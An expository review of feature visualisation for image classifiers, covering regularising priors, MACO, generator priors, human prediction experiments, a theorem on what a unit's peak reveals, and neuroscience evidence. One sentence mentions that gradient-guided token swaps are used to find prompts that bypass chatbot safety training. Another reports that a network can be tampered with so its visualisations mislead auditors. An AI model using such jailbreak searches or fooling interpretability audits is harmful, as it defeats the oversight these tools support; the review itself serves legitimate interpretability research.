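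On larger networks trained on photographs, the same search usually produces an image that looks like television static. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, shows an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but no person would. The static consists of high frequencies, meaning the brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

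Simple arithmetic explains much of this. A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels contains 154,587 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and raising any one of them by 1 changes the activation by 0.01, up for some numbers and down for others. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation would increase it by about 15, and nobody would notice the change to the image. These changes don't have to form a shape. Nearly the same search, started from a real photograph, produces adversarial examples, such as an image that might still look like a school bus to a person but that the network labels "ostrich".

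In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) attribute part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say they don't fully understand the rest. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates.

The noisy image is a correct result, since the unit does respond strongly to it. But researchers usually want to know what the unit detects in ordinary photographs. To find that out, they have to build into the search some information about what ordinary photographs are like.

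### Making the picture look natural

The usual way is to subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images:

x* = the x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

The number λ sets the weight of naturalness relative to activation. The literature calls R a regulariser or a *prior*. It constrains the image, not the network's training. Instead of using a formula for R, a researcher can apply an operation to the image at each step, such as a slight blur. Yosinski and colleagues, in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), got clearer images by combining several of these methods.

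| Device | Effect on the picture | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise extreme pixel values (a norm penalty) | Tones down glaring colours | Does not target differences between neighbouring pixels |
| Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur at each step | Removes fine noise | Weakens real edges too |
| Shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step | Removes patterns that work only in one exact position | Can hide a unit's real sensitivity to position or angle |
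| Change the centre of the image more than the edges | Gives one central object instead of scattered fragments | Centres the object even if its position makes no difference to the unit |

Randomly shifting the image during optimisation reduces static, because static raises the activation only while each pixel lines up with the right weights. A shift of a few pixels breaks that alignment, but a dog's ear still raises the activation after being moved that far.

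Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a change of coordinates, searching over the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes, and the Fourier transform gives each wave's *magnitude* (how strong it is) and *phase* (where its peaks lie). They scaled the waves so that the search no longer favoured fine ones. The search can still produce any image, but the new coordinates change its path and therefore which local maximum it reaches. Their full method ran for 2,560 steps, each with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%.

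The recipe works poorly on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it on the class outputs of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. On average, the pictures contained far more fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Fel and colleagues had not seen this in older networks such as VGG. Their own method, MACO, copies the magnitude of every wave from the average ImageNet photograph and searches only over the phases:

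x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, r is the list of magnitudes, and φ is the list of phases. The phases are left free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes gives every picture a natural amount of fine detail, so there is no λ to tune.

### A generator as prior

A prior can also come from a second neural network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, trained to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and searched over codes:

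y* = the y that maximises a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The results are now limited to images that the generator can produce. Many of them, such as those of table lamps and lipsticks, look almost like photographs.

The choice of prior affects what one concludes about the network. With hand-made priors, the image for the bell pepper output shows scattered pieces of shiny green skin, which suggests that the network has learned only local clues. With the generator, images for class outputs often show whole objects. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded from this that the network captures an object's overall structure, but the objects may be whole because of the generator.

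To test whether the generator forces every picture to look normal, they trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They then used the same generator on all three networks. It does not force every picture to look normal, because its images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail.

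The test is weaker on this point because a network that has to tell shuffled photographs from ordinary ones must learn something about how the parts of an image fit together. A network trained only on ordinary photographs doesn't have to, so the generator could still be the reason its images show whole lamps.

Another experiment gives better evidence that details of the pictures come from the unit. The pictures for animals such as the tabby cat often showed patches of fur instead of a whole animal. Only 3% of the tabby photographs showed the cat in a standard pose. When Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues moved such photographs into a separate class and retrained the network, the picture for the new class showed a standing cat seen from the front.

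However, the generator draws faces badly, and its pictures get worse the more the network under study differs from CaffeNet, whose features it learned to turn back into images. A face may therefore be missing because of the generator rather than the network under study. The team also chose the settings that produced the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit.

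### How much of the picture comes from the unit

A stronger prior gives a more natural picture, but more of that picture comes from the prior and less from the unit. With no prior, the result looks like static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert put real photographs at the other extreme, where it is again uncertain whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that if a synthetic image for the lawn mower unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. That is reasonable with a weak prior, but a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

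Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off on the class outputs of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They switched off the random transformations and recorded the target output's activation and the FID, which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs.

| Method | Activation | FID (lower is more natural) |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with random crops and added noise | 5.05 | 208 |
| MACO with added noise only | 8.18 | 299 |
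| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 325 |
| 2017 recipe | 3.22 | 259 |
| 2017 recipe without transformations | 12.4 | 313 |

For both methods, removing the transformations more than doubles the activation and makes the pictures less natural. But when both use their transformations, MACO produces higher activation and more natural pictures than the 2017 recipe, so a better prior can sometimes improve the picture without reducing the activation.

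Other classifiers also recognise MACO's pictures more often. Six other networks assigned pictures made from ResNetV2 to the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 recipe. This shows that the pictures are typical of their class, but not that they reveal anything peculiar to ResNetV2, which is often what a researcher wants to find.

Fel and colleagues concede that a picture may have to depart from natural images to reveal misleading cues that a network has learned. If a unit responds to a fine texture that people ignore, the texture is evidence that the network has learned a non-human concept, but a prior that favours natural images may remove it from the picture. The resulting pictures will tend to look like human concepts whether or not the units represent them.

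Newer methods have not removed this problem. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) generated images for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer by searching over combinations of waves, with random transformations. All four models produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "Monarch butterfly", though the transformer's images were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi infer that the images capture global structure, not just local texture. But spots are a texture, and one of the networks, MobileNet, produced repeated clusters of ladybugs.

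Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, changed the gradient that the search follows instead of penalising the image. An ordinary gradient is zero wherever a ReLU is switched off, so it can miss parts of a pattern that are only weakly present. Their method lets part of the gradient through these ReLUs, depending on how close each one was to switching on, and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. They start from a real photograph and take only three to ten steps. When the target is "ostrich", the search adds necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contain no ostrich, while the ordinary gradient adds mostly noise under the same settings.

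Satkiewicz and colleagues use no explicit prior, but two parts of their method partly substitute for one. The softened gradient smooths by roughly averaging over nearby inputs, and the starting photograph supplies most of the final image. The result shows which changes to that photograph increase the network's "ostrich" output, which is narrower than what the output responds to in general.

### Choosing the target

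In a convolutional network, the search can maximise one activation at a single position or the activations of a whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly maximised whole channels. Maximising all the units in a layer produces DeepDream images, in which patterns that strongly activate the layer appear all over the image.

For a class output there are two options. The network first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities:

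p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A search for an image with a high class probability can succeed by removing evidence for the other classes. With two classes, for example, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, but so do logits of 0 and −2, although the evidence for the first class is weaker. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking pictures by maximising logits, which are better for showing what a class looks like. But Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. Probabilities are therefore better for showing what distinguishes a class from similar ones.

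The search can also target a direction, maximising the weighted sum v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … instead of a single activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and got black-and-white mosaics. Images for random directions also often looked meaningful, but less often than those for single units, which fits the result of the rotation control.

Feature visualisation can help check whether a direction labelled with a concept responds to that concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (*Probing the Probes*, 2025) trained probes to find directions in an image classifier for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building". The probes detected their concepts with an average accuracy of 81%. A second set of probes, trained to pick out images that the first set had wrongly accepted, still reached 74% without any examples of the concept. Much of the accuracy evidently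 came from things that merely tend to accompany the concept. The researchers used feature visualisation to see what each direction responds to.

### One unit, several pictures

The search ends with one picture, but a unit may respond to several quite different things. Take a unit with two inputs that computes

a(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, 0.9·x₂)

on inputs of length at most 1. Start at (0.5, 0.2). Since 0.5 is larger than 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, only x₁ affects the activation and the gradient is (1, 0). A step of 0.5 leads to (1.0, 0.2), which is slightly too long, and shortening it to length 1 gives (0.98, 0.20). The next two steps give (0.99, 0.13) and (1.00, 0.09), and the search ends at (1, 0), where the activation is 1.

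If the search starts at (0.2, 0.5) instead, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 is the larger number, so the gradient is (0, 0.9) and the search ends at (0, 1) with an activation of 0.9. Half of all possible starting points lead to each endpoint.

Either picture alone suggests that the unit ignores the input set to 0. Keeping only the stronger picture leaves out (0, 1). Averaging the two, which Erhan and colleagues mention as an option, gives (0.5, 0.5), to which the unit responds with only 0.5. A prior can also change which picture scores higher. With a penalty of 0.2·|x₁|, (1, 0) scores 0.8 and (0, 1) scores 0.9, although the unit has not changed.

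In real networks, how much the starting image matters depends on the kind of image. Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images for each unit, and most of them led to roughly the same pattern. With larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single maximum. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, different random starts often give similar pictures in later networks too. For random starts, then, the sceptics' complaint that the result is extremely sensitive to the starting image is too sweeping. But agreement between random starts doesn't show that the unit responds to only one thing, because they may all lead to the same maximum and miss others.

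Searches that start from real photographs can produce very different pictures of the same class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten groups by the activations they produce in a late layer. For each group they averaged 15 typical photographs and started the search from the blurred result. For "grocery store", this produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first for some of the fruit pictures, and "grocery store" second. This method finds variety that random starts miss, but part of each picture comes from the averaged photographs.

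Another approach is to reward variety directly. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, search for a batch of images that all activate a unit strongly while differing from one another as much as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add a similar term to the objective, which corrected their first impression of one unit in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1). The ordinary picture suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which pointed to fur instead, and the photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Rewarding variety can also add unrelated details, including eyes.

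For another GoogLeNet unit, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. This unit is polysemantic, but a single picture could easily have made it look as if it detected only animals. One possible explanation is that the network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units.

It is impossible to tell from the pictures alone whether a unit is polysemantic or represents one varied concept. In the two-input example, x₁ and x₂ could stand for fruit shelves and shop fronts, or for cats and cars, and the mathematics would be the same. People count the first pair as one concept because they already have the concept "grocery store". Varied pictures can therefore be evidence against the single-unit claim when no human concept covers everything they show, but a person has to judge whether one does.

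### Text

Erhan and colleagues point out that the method works for any network in which one can compute the gradient, which includes language models. But language models are harder to apply it to, because the method changes the input in small steps and a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The search can adjust an embedding to increase the activation, but it will almost always end at a list of numbers that doesn't match any token.

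Rounding to the nearest real token may lose most of the effect. Suppose the two-input unit belongs to a language model with only two tokens, A at (0.8, 0.1) and B at (0.1, 0.5). A search that ends at (0, 1) rounds to B. This gives an activation of 0.45, although A would have given 0.8.

A better approach is to swap whole tokens. If e is the embedding of the present token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the gradient gives an estimate of what the swap would do:

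change in a ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂a/∂e

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, but only about 500,000 ways to swap one token in a given prompt. A single gradient calculation ranks all the swaps by their estimated effect. The estimates are rough because a swap is a large change, so the search runs the most promising candidates through the model, keeps the best and repeats. Researchers use the same kind of search to find prompts that bypass a chatbot's safety training.

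This objective does not favour readable text, so the optimised prompts tend to be strings of unrelated words, word fragments and punctuation, perhaps with a few words that hint at what the unit detects. A penalty on text that is improbable under a language model pushes the prompt towards ordinary sentences, and so plays the same role as a natural-image prior. The trade-off is also the same as for images, since a fluent prompt will usually activate the unit less, and some of its words will be there only for grammar.

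The pattern in a neuron's top examples can change with the collection of sentences they are drawn from, as it did for neuron 221 in BERT. Optimised prompts avoid this problem, but a search that starts from one random string may still find only one of such a neuron's patterns.

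## Checking whether the image can be trusted

A feature visualisation activates its unit very strongly, but researchers mostly use it to learn how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Part of the image comes from the prior, and the search may have missed other things that activate the unit. An image that looks convincingly like a dog's head may therefore lead people to expect the wrong responses. The most direct check is to show people the images and ask them to predict how the unit will respond.

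### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on hidden units of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They generated their images with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Each trial had three steps.

1. The participant sees reference images for one unit, usually nine that activate it as strongly as possible and nine that activate it as weakly as possible. They are either all synthetic or all photographs from ImageNet.
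2. Two new photographs appear. One comes from the very top of the unit's range of activations and the other from the very bottom.
3. The participant picks the photograph that should activate the unit strongly, and rates how confident they are.

Guessing gives 50%, and participants who saw no reference images scored close to that. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
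|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (first experiment, 10 people) | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment, 23 people) | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strong image only (second experiment) | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The synthetic images clearly contain some information about the units, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, were more helpful every time. Participants in the first experiment also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident with the photographs. Publications often print a single image per unit, but a single synthetic image raised accuracy only to about 65% (last row).

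People with experience of convolutional networks did no better with feature visualisations than lay people, which gives little support to the common suspicion that it takes an expert to read them. Participants did slightly better on units picked for their clear images than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was not significant, so there was also little support for the common suspicion that authors publish only their best examples.

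One objection is that the test favours photographs over synthetic images, because participants also choose between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method's purpose is to explain responses to natural inputs. That answers the objection, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommended synthetic images for separating what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause, and the test does not measure whether the images help with this. If every lawn mower stands on grass, a participant who wrongly believes that a lawn mower unit detects grass will still pick the right photograph.

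People can also succeed in this task without a human concept, because they can match two images by colour or texture without being able to say what the images have in common. This is how participants could score 82% here even though the volunteers of Gale and colleagues rarely saw a common object in the images for hidden units. In interviews after the experiments, participants called some of the images intuitive and said that others matched no concept they understood. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when someone chose correctly.

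### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that should be easier for people who know what causes a unit to activate. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a square of 90 × 90 pixels with a plain colour. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who has learned that a unit responds to the mower and not to the grass should choose the copy in which the mower is visible.

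Participants chose correctly in 67 ± 4% of trials with synthetic reference images, and in 66% to 67% with photographs or a mixture of the two. They reached 60 ± 3% even without reference images, because the main object in a photograph is often what the unit responds to. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives 63%.

The synthetic images therefore improved people's scores by about seven percentage points over guessing without help, but had no measurable advantage over photographs. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and did only one to six points better. The task is coarse, though, because a square of fixed size can hide half the mower and some of the grass. People also did better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit. A finer intervention might reveal an advantage that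 this one missed.

A better visualisation method might also help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of the newer MACO method with 174 participants and the same kind of covered photographs. The type of visualisation significantly affected people's chances of choosing correctly. However, all the units came from the output layer, where training ties each unit to a named class, so the result doesn't show that MACO would help with hidden units, which are the ones in dispute.

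### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

All the hidden units in these experiments came from InceptionV1, the network on which researchers had largely developed the recipe. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs on nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people, and about 76,000 responses passed quality checks. They had reason to expect larger and better-trained networks to do well, because such networks make decisions more like those of people and because having more units makes it less necessary for one unit to represent several features.

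Neither expectation held. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was then almost ten years old. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic images on vision transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted way to produce them. For the networks they did test, synthetic images were always less helpful than photographs, and they tended to be less helpful the more accurate the network was. Some of that decline may come from how the images were made rather than from the networks. The team adjusted the number of steps and the reward for variety to each network, but kept the rest of a method that others had tuned on GoogLeNet.

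For two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, they also made the choice slightly harder by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of from the very end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images.

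This result is more damaging than the gap between synthetic and natural images. People who had studied the images could recognise the few photographs that activate a unit most, but could hardly recognise others that still activate it strongly. The activations thinned out smoothly towards the top, without separate peaks, so they gave no sign of a less damaging explanation, that a unit responds to one thing at the extreme and to another just below it.

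### A correction to the baseline

These percentages are judged against a chance score of 50%, which may be too low a baseline. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the choice between two photographs for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. Such photographs show almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

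The likely reason is that participants can answer by elimination. They also see the images that activate the unit least, so if those show corn, they can reject the test photograph with corn in it without knowing what the unit detects. The effect is large enough to reverse the comparison between two models. In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, which made ResNet-50 look easier to interpret. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 scored about 26 points above its own.

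The control suggests that some of the 82% score for synthetic images in 2020 reflects knowledge of what the units don't respond to. But it used natural references and different networks, so one can't simply subtract ten points from the 82%. In the condition with a single strong image, participants scored 65%, and they couldn't answer by elimination because they had no examples of what the unit doesn't respond to.

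Colin and colleagues then replaced the two-way choice with tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and maps of where each photograph activates the feature. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, or described the feature in their own words. The features were directions in six vision transformers, not single units, and 377 people passed the quality checks. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86. People can evidently learn a good deal about such features from these materials, but the experiment doesn't show how much they learned from the MACO image, because everyone saw all three kinds of material.

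People who judge these images by eye can be confident and still be wrong. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that network.

### Does the network treat the image like a photograph?

Tests on people can't explain why synthetic images help so little, but Freiesleben and König suggest a reason. They think activation maximisation probes a network in regions where it had no training data. Networks trained on the same data, with equally good test results, can behave quite differently there. They accept that probing such regions can help find bugs, but consider it a poor guide to how a network handles the inputs it was trained for.

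Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this worry into a measurement. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network looks for in photographs of cats, then feeding it back into the network should activate roughly the same units as those photographs do, in the hidden layers as well as at the output. The check compares three correlations in each layer:

- r_same, between the activations for two photographs of the same class;
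- r_diff, between the activations for two photographs of different classes;
- r_vis, between the activations for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class.

They used rank correlations, which compare the order of the activations and ignore their exact sizes. The score for a layer is

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of another class do. As an invented example, suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.30 in some layer, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.10, and a cat photograph and a cat visualisation at 0.12. The score is then (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

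Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to InceptionV1, using ten randomly chosen classes and ten visualisations for each. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat produced activations about as unlike those for cat photographs as photographs of pizzas or airplanes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The mismatch extends beyond the earliest layers into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as detecting parts of objects. A mismatch in only the earliest layers would matter little, because a cat drawn with unusual colours and lines is still a cat. The search seems to have found an image that produces the "cat" output through different intermediate steps from those that photographs produce.

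To test whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, Geirhos and colleagues calculated the same-class and different-class correlations for two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs from the same unfamiliar class still produced more similar activations than an ImageNet photograph and a visualisation did. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although visualisations may be much more unfamiliar than these photographs.

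The check covered less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests: one network, one visualisation recipe, and only units in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues chose that layer because training fixes what each of its units should respond to, so there is no doubt about which photographs to compare. For a hidden unit, researchers are still trying to discover which photographs are the right ones. A search for an image that activates a unit in an early layer also passes through far fewer layers, so it has less room to take a different route from the one photographs take. The results for "cat" outputs therefore don't show how visualisations of curve detectors would do on the same check.

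The comparison also includes the position of every activation, not just its channel. Photographs of a class tend to have one object near the middle, whereas a visualisation may have six eyes and four ears scattered across the image. Part of the mismatch may therefore arise because the visualisation, even if it contains the right parts, has them in unusual places. That would be a milder fault than showing the wrong features, but still a reason not to read the image as a typical cat.

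The check can expose a bad image, but passing it would not make an image trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One of its units responds only to the grass, but the visualisation shows a realistic cow on a meadow. The image would pass because the network would process it much as it processes the photographs, and most viewers would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Photographs that strongly activate the unit pass automatically, but they don't show whether it responds to the cow or the grass either.

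One recent method nearly builds this check into the search. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) take reference photographs, such as photographs of bananas for the banana output, and look for an image whose activations in selected layers have the same distribution in each channel as those of the references, instead of maximising the activation. An image filled with fifty copies of one pattern would produce far too many high activations, so the method avoids the repetition that they find in older visualisations of large networks. For hidden units, they also weight each activation by how much it contributes to the target unit. Otherwise, the grass behind an animal could appear in the image just because it was in the references.

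The images look much cleaner. But images that copy the statistics of photographs should also produce activations more like those of photographs, so a good score on the check is weaker evidence that the image reveals something about the unit. And if a researcher uses the photographs that activate a unit most as references, the image summarises those photographs, including anything misleading about them.

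Someone with access to a network can also deliberately alter it so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an auditor shouldn't rely on visualisations of a network that someone else trained.

### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

Better methods might fix the mismatch in activations, but a more basic limit would remain. A unit is a function from images to numbers, and the search can at best find the images where this function is highest and lowest. Geirhos and colleagues asked how much one can conclude about the rest of the function from these two points, even if the search finds them perfectly.

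Take functions of a single number x between 0 and 1, and compare

f(x) = x

with a function g that stays near 0 for most of the way and then shoots up:

g(x) = 0.01x for x up to 0.9, then a straight line up to g(1) = 1

Both functions are lowest at x = 0, where they equal 0, and highest at x = 1, where they equal 1, so a perfect visualisation method would return the same results for both. But at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is 0.008. Someone who sees only the two extremes can't tell whether the unit is closer to its maximum or its minimum at that point.

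If a function's lowest value is f_min and its highest is f_max, a person who always guesses the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. The general theorem shows that knowing the two extreme points and their values can't guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any rule that makes predictions from this information, and for any function f, there is another function f′ with the same extremes for which the rule is somewhere wrong by at least half the range.

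The proof uses a pair of functions like f and g, but further apart. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The other climbs steadily from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. A search could return x = 0 and x = 1 as the extremes of both. At x = 0.5, the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any single prediction a person makes for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

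A person can work out the whole function from its extremes if they know a tight enough limit on its slope. If the slope never exceeds 1, f(x) = x is the only function that climbs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. If the slope may reach 2, both members of the pair are possible. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't rule out either member, because networks can compute both exactly. Knowing that the function never falls as x rises doesn't either, because this is true of both.

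With more than one input, even a weighted sum can be ambiguous. Take two inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose the search finds the unit's lowest value, 0, at (0, 1) and its highest, 1, at (1, 0). The unit could be computing x₁ or 1 − x₂, which differ at (1, 1), where the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. This ambiguity arises because the search limits each input separately. If it limits the length of the whole input instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best input is proportional to the unit's weights and the ambiguity disappears. The theorem therefore does not apply to every possible unit, but the exceptions are much simpler than the hidden units people want to understand.

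### Does the worst case matter in practice?

One could object that this result only describes the worst case. For every unit that an image describes well, there could be another with the same image that behaves differently, but training may rarely produce it. The tests on people partly support this objection. They used units from networks trained in the ordinary way, and on average people predicted better with synthetic images than without them. When people had to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, they scored clearly below chance on only one unit.

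Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of reading an image can happen to suit a particular unit without violating the theorem. They add that a reader who does well on one function must do badly on some other, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. Their counterexamples are functions made of a few straight segments, which a network could easily learn. But they don't know how often training produces units like these.

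I think the reply is half right. The human tests show that feature visualisations have some use, and the theorem doesn't contradict that. But most of those tests used photographs from the very ends of a unit's range, where f and g agree. The two differ in between, so the tests with photographs from the 99th percentile are more relevant, and in those the advantage of synthetic images almost vanished. That is roughly what one would expect if a unit's peak were a poor guide to its lower values. It doesn't prove that the theorem explains the result, since the images could also have been poor for other reasons.

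Weak evidence also suggests that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply its path turned in the first steps. People had tended to do better at predicting units whose paths started out straighter, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and accuracy. A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02), so the researchers treat the finding as preliminary.

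The theorem applies to natural examples too, because the nine photographs that activate a unit most are also points near its peak. Two units can share all nine and still respond differently to everything else. Photographs did better than synthetic images in most of the tests, but they became much less helpful once the test photographs were less extreme.

### Images that excite real neurons

Some of the best evidence for activation maximisation comes from neuroscience, where the target can be a living cell. Two of the three 2019 studies that Geirhos and colleagues list as using such methods recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys. Bashivan and colleagues used a deep network to predict how recorded sites in the cortex would respond to images. They searched for images that maximised the predicted response of a chosen site, then showed them to the monkey. Ponce and colleagues used a neuron's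 actual firing, rather than a model's predictions, to guide a search through the images that a generator network could produce. In both experiments, the synthesised images could evoke stronger responses from neurons than the natural images used for comparison.

The first design is a severe test of the method, because an image that worked only through some quirk of the network would probably not have excited the monkey's neurons. The image did excite them, which suggests that at least some synthesised images capture patterns that visual systems respond to more generally, and counts against the view that such images are mere artefacts of the search.

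These experiments support less about artificial units than they may seem to. They confirmed that an image excites a neuron very strongly, but nobody doubts that a feature visualisation does the same to its unit, because anyone can measure it. How the neuron or unit responds to ordinary scenes is a separate question, as f and g show. The images also come without labels, so a neuron that responds to a curved shape with a dark spot in it need not stand for "eye", and the same is true of an artificial unit with a similar image.

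### Clearer images from adversarially trained networks

Some networks produce much better images than others, which is another point in favour. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered with tiny changes chosen to mislead it, until such changes no longer affect its answers much. A plain search produces static because ordinary networks are sensitive to these changes. When a network is less sensitive, the search has to change the image more visibly to raise the activation, and the results tend to be cleaner and more coherent.

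This fits the theorem well. If small changes in a network's input change its output only a little, its slope is effectively limited, and a limited slope is one of the few things that make a peak informative. But the limit would have to be quite strict to guarantee anything, and adversarial training only pushes a network toward such a limit.

Adversarial training can also make synthetic images more helpful to people. In their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues included a ResNet-50 with adversarial training and one without. People who saw synthetic images did significantly better on the adversarially trained version than on the other, and better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. Natural photographs were still far more helpful, even for this network. Its synthetic images also remain very different from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier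 to tell the two apart using images from InceptionV1, and it was 99.19% accurate on images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

If the units of an adversarially trained network look more like detectors of human concepts, that is evidence about networks trained that way, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network has the same concepts obscured by noise in the images. Adversarial training may have changed what the network learned as well as how clearly the images show it.

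### How to use the images

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore what a unit responds to, and then testing any resulting hypothesis without the visualisation. They also recommend always combining the images with other methods, such as examples from a dataset, as Olah and colleagues had advised. In the covering task, people scored no higher with a mixture of synthetic images and photographs than with photographs alone, but showing both is useful because they can differ. If the synthetic image contains grass and some of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly don't, the researcher can test whether grass affects the unit's response.

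The photographs should come from the whole range of the unit's activations, not just from the top. A row from the 99th percentile, one from the 90th and one from the middle would have made the difference between f and g obvious. Photographs that barely activate the unit are also useful. In the 2020 experiments, people predicted better when they saw photographs from both extremes.

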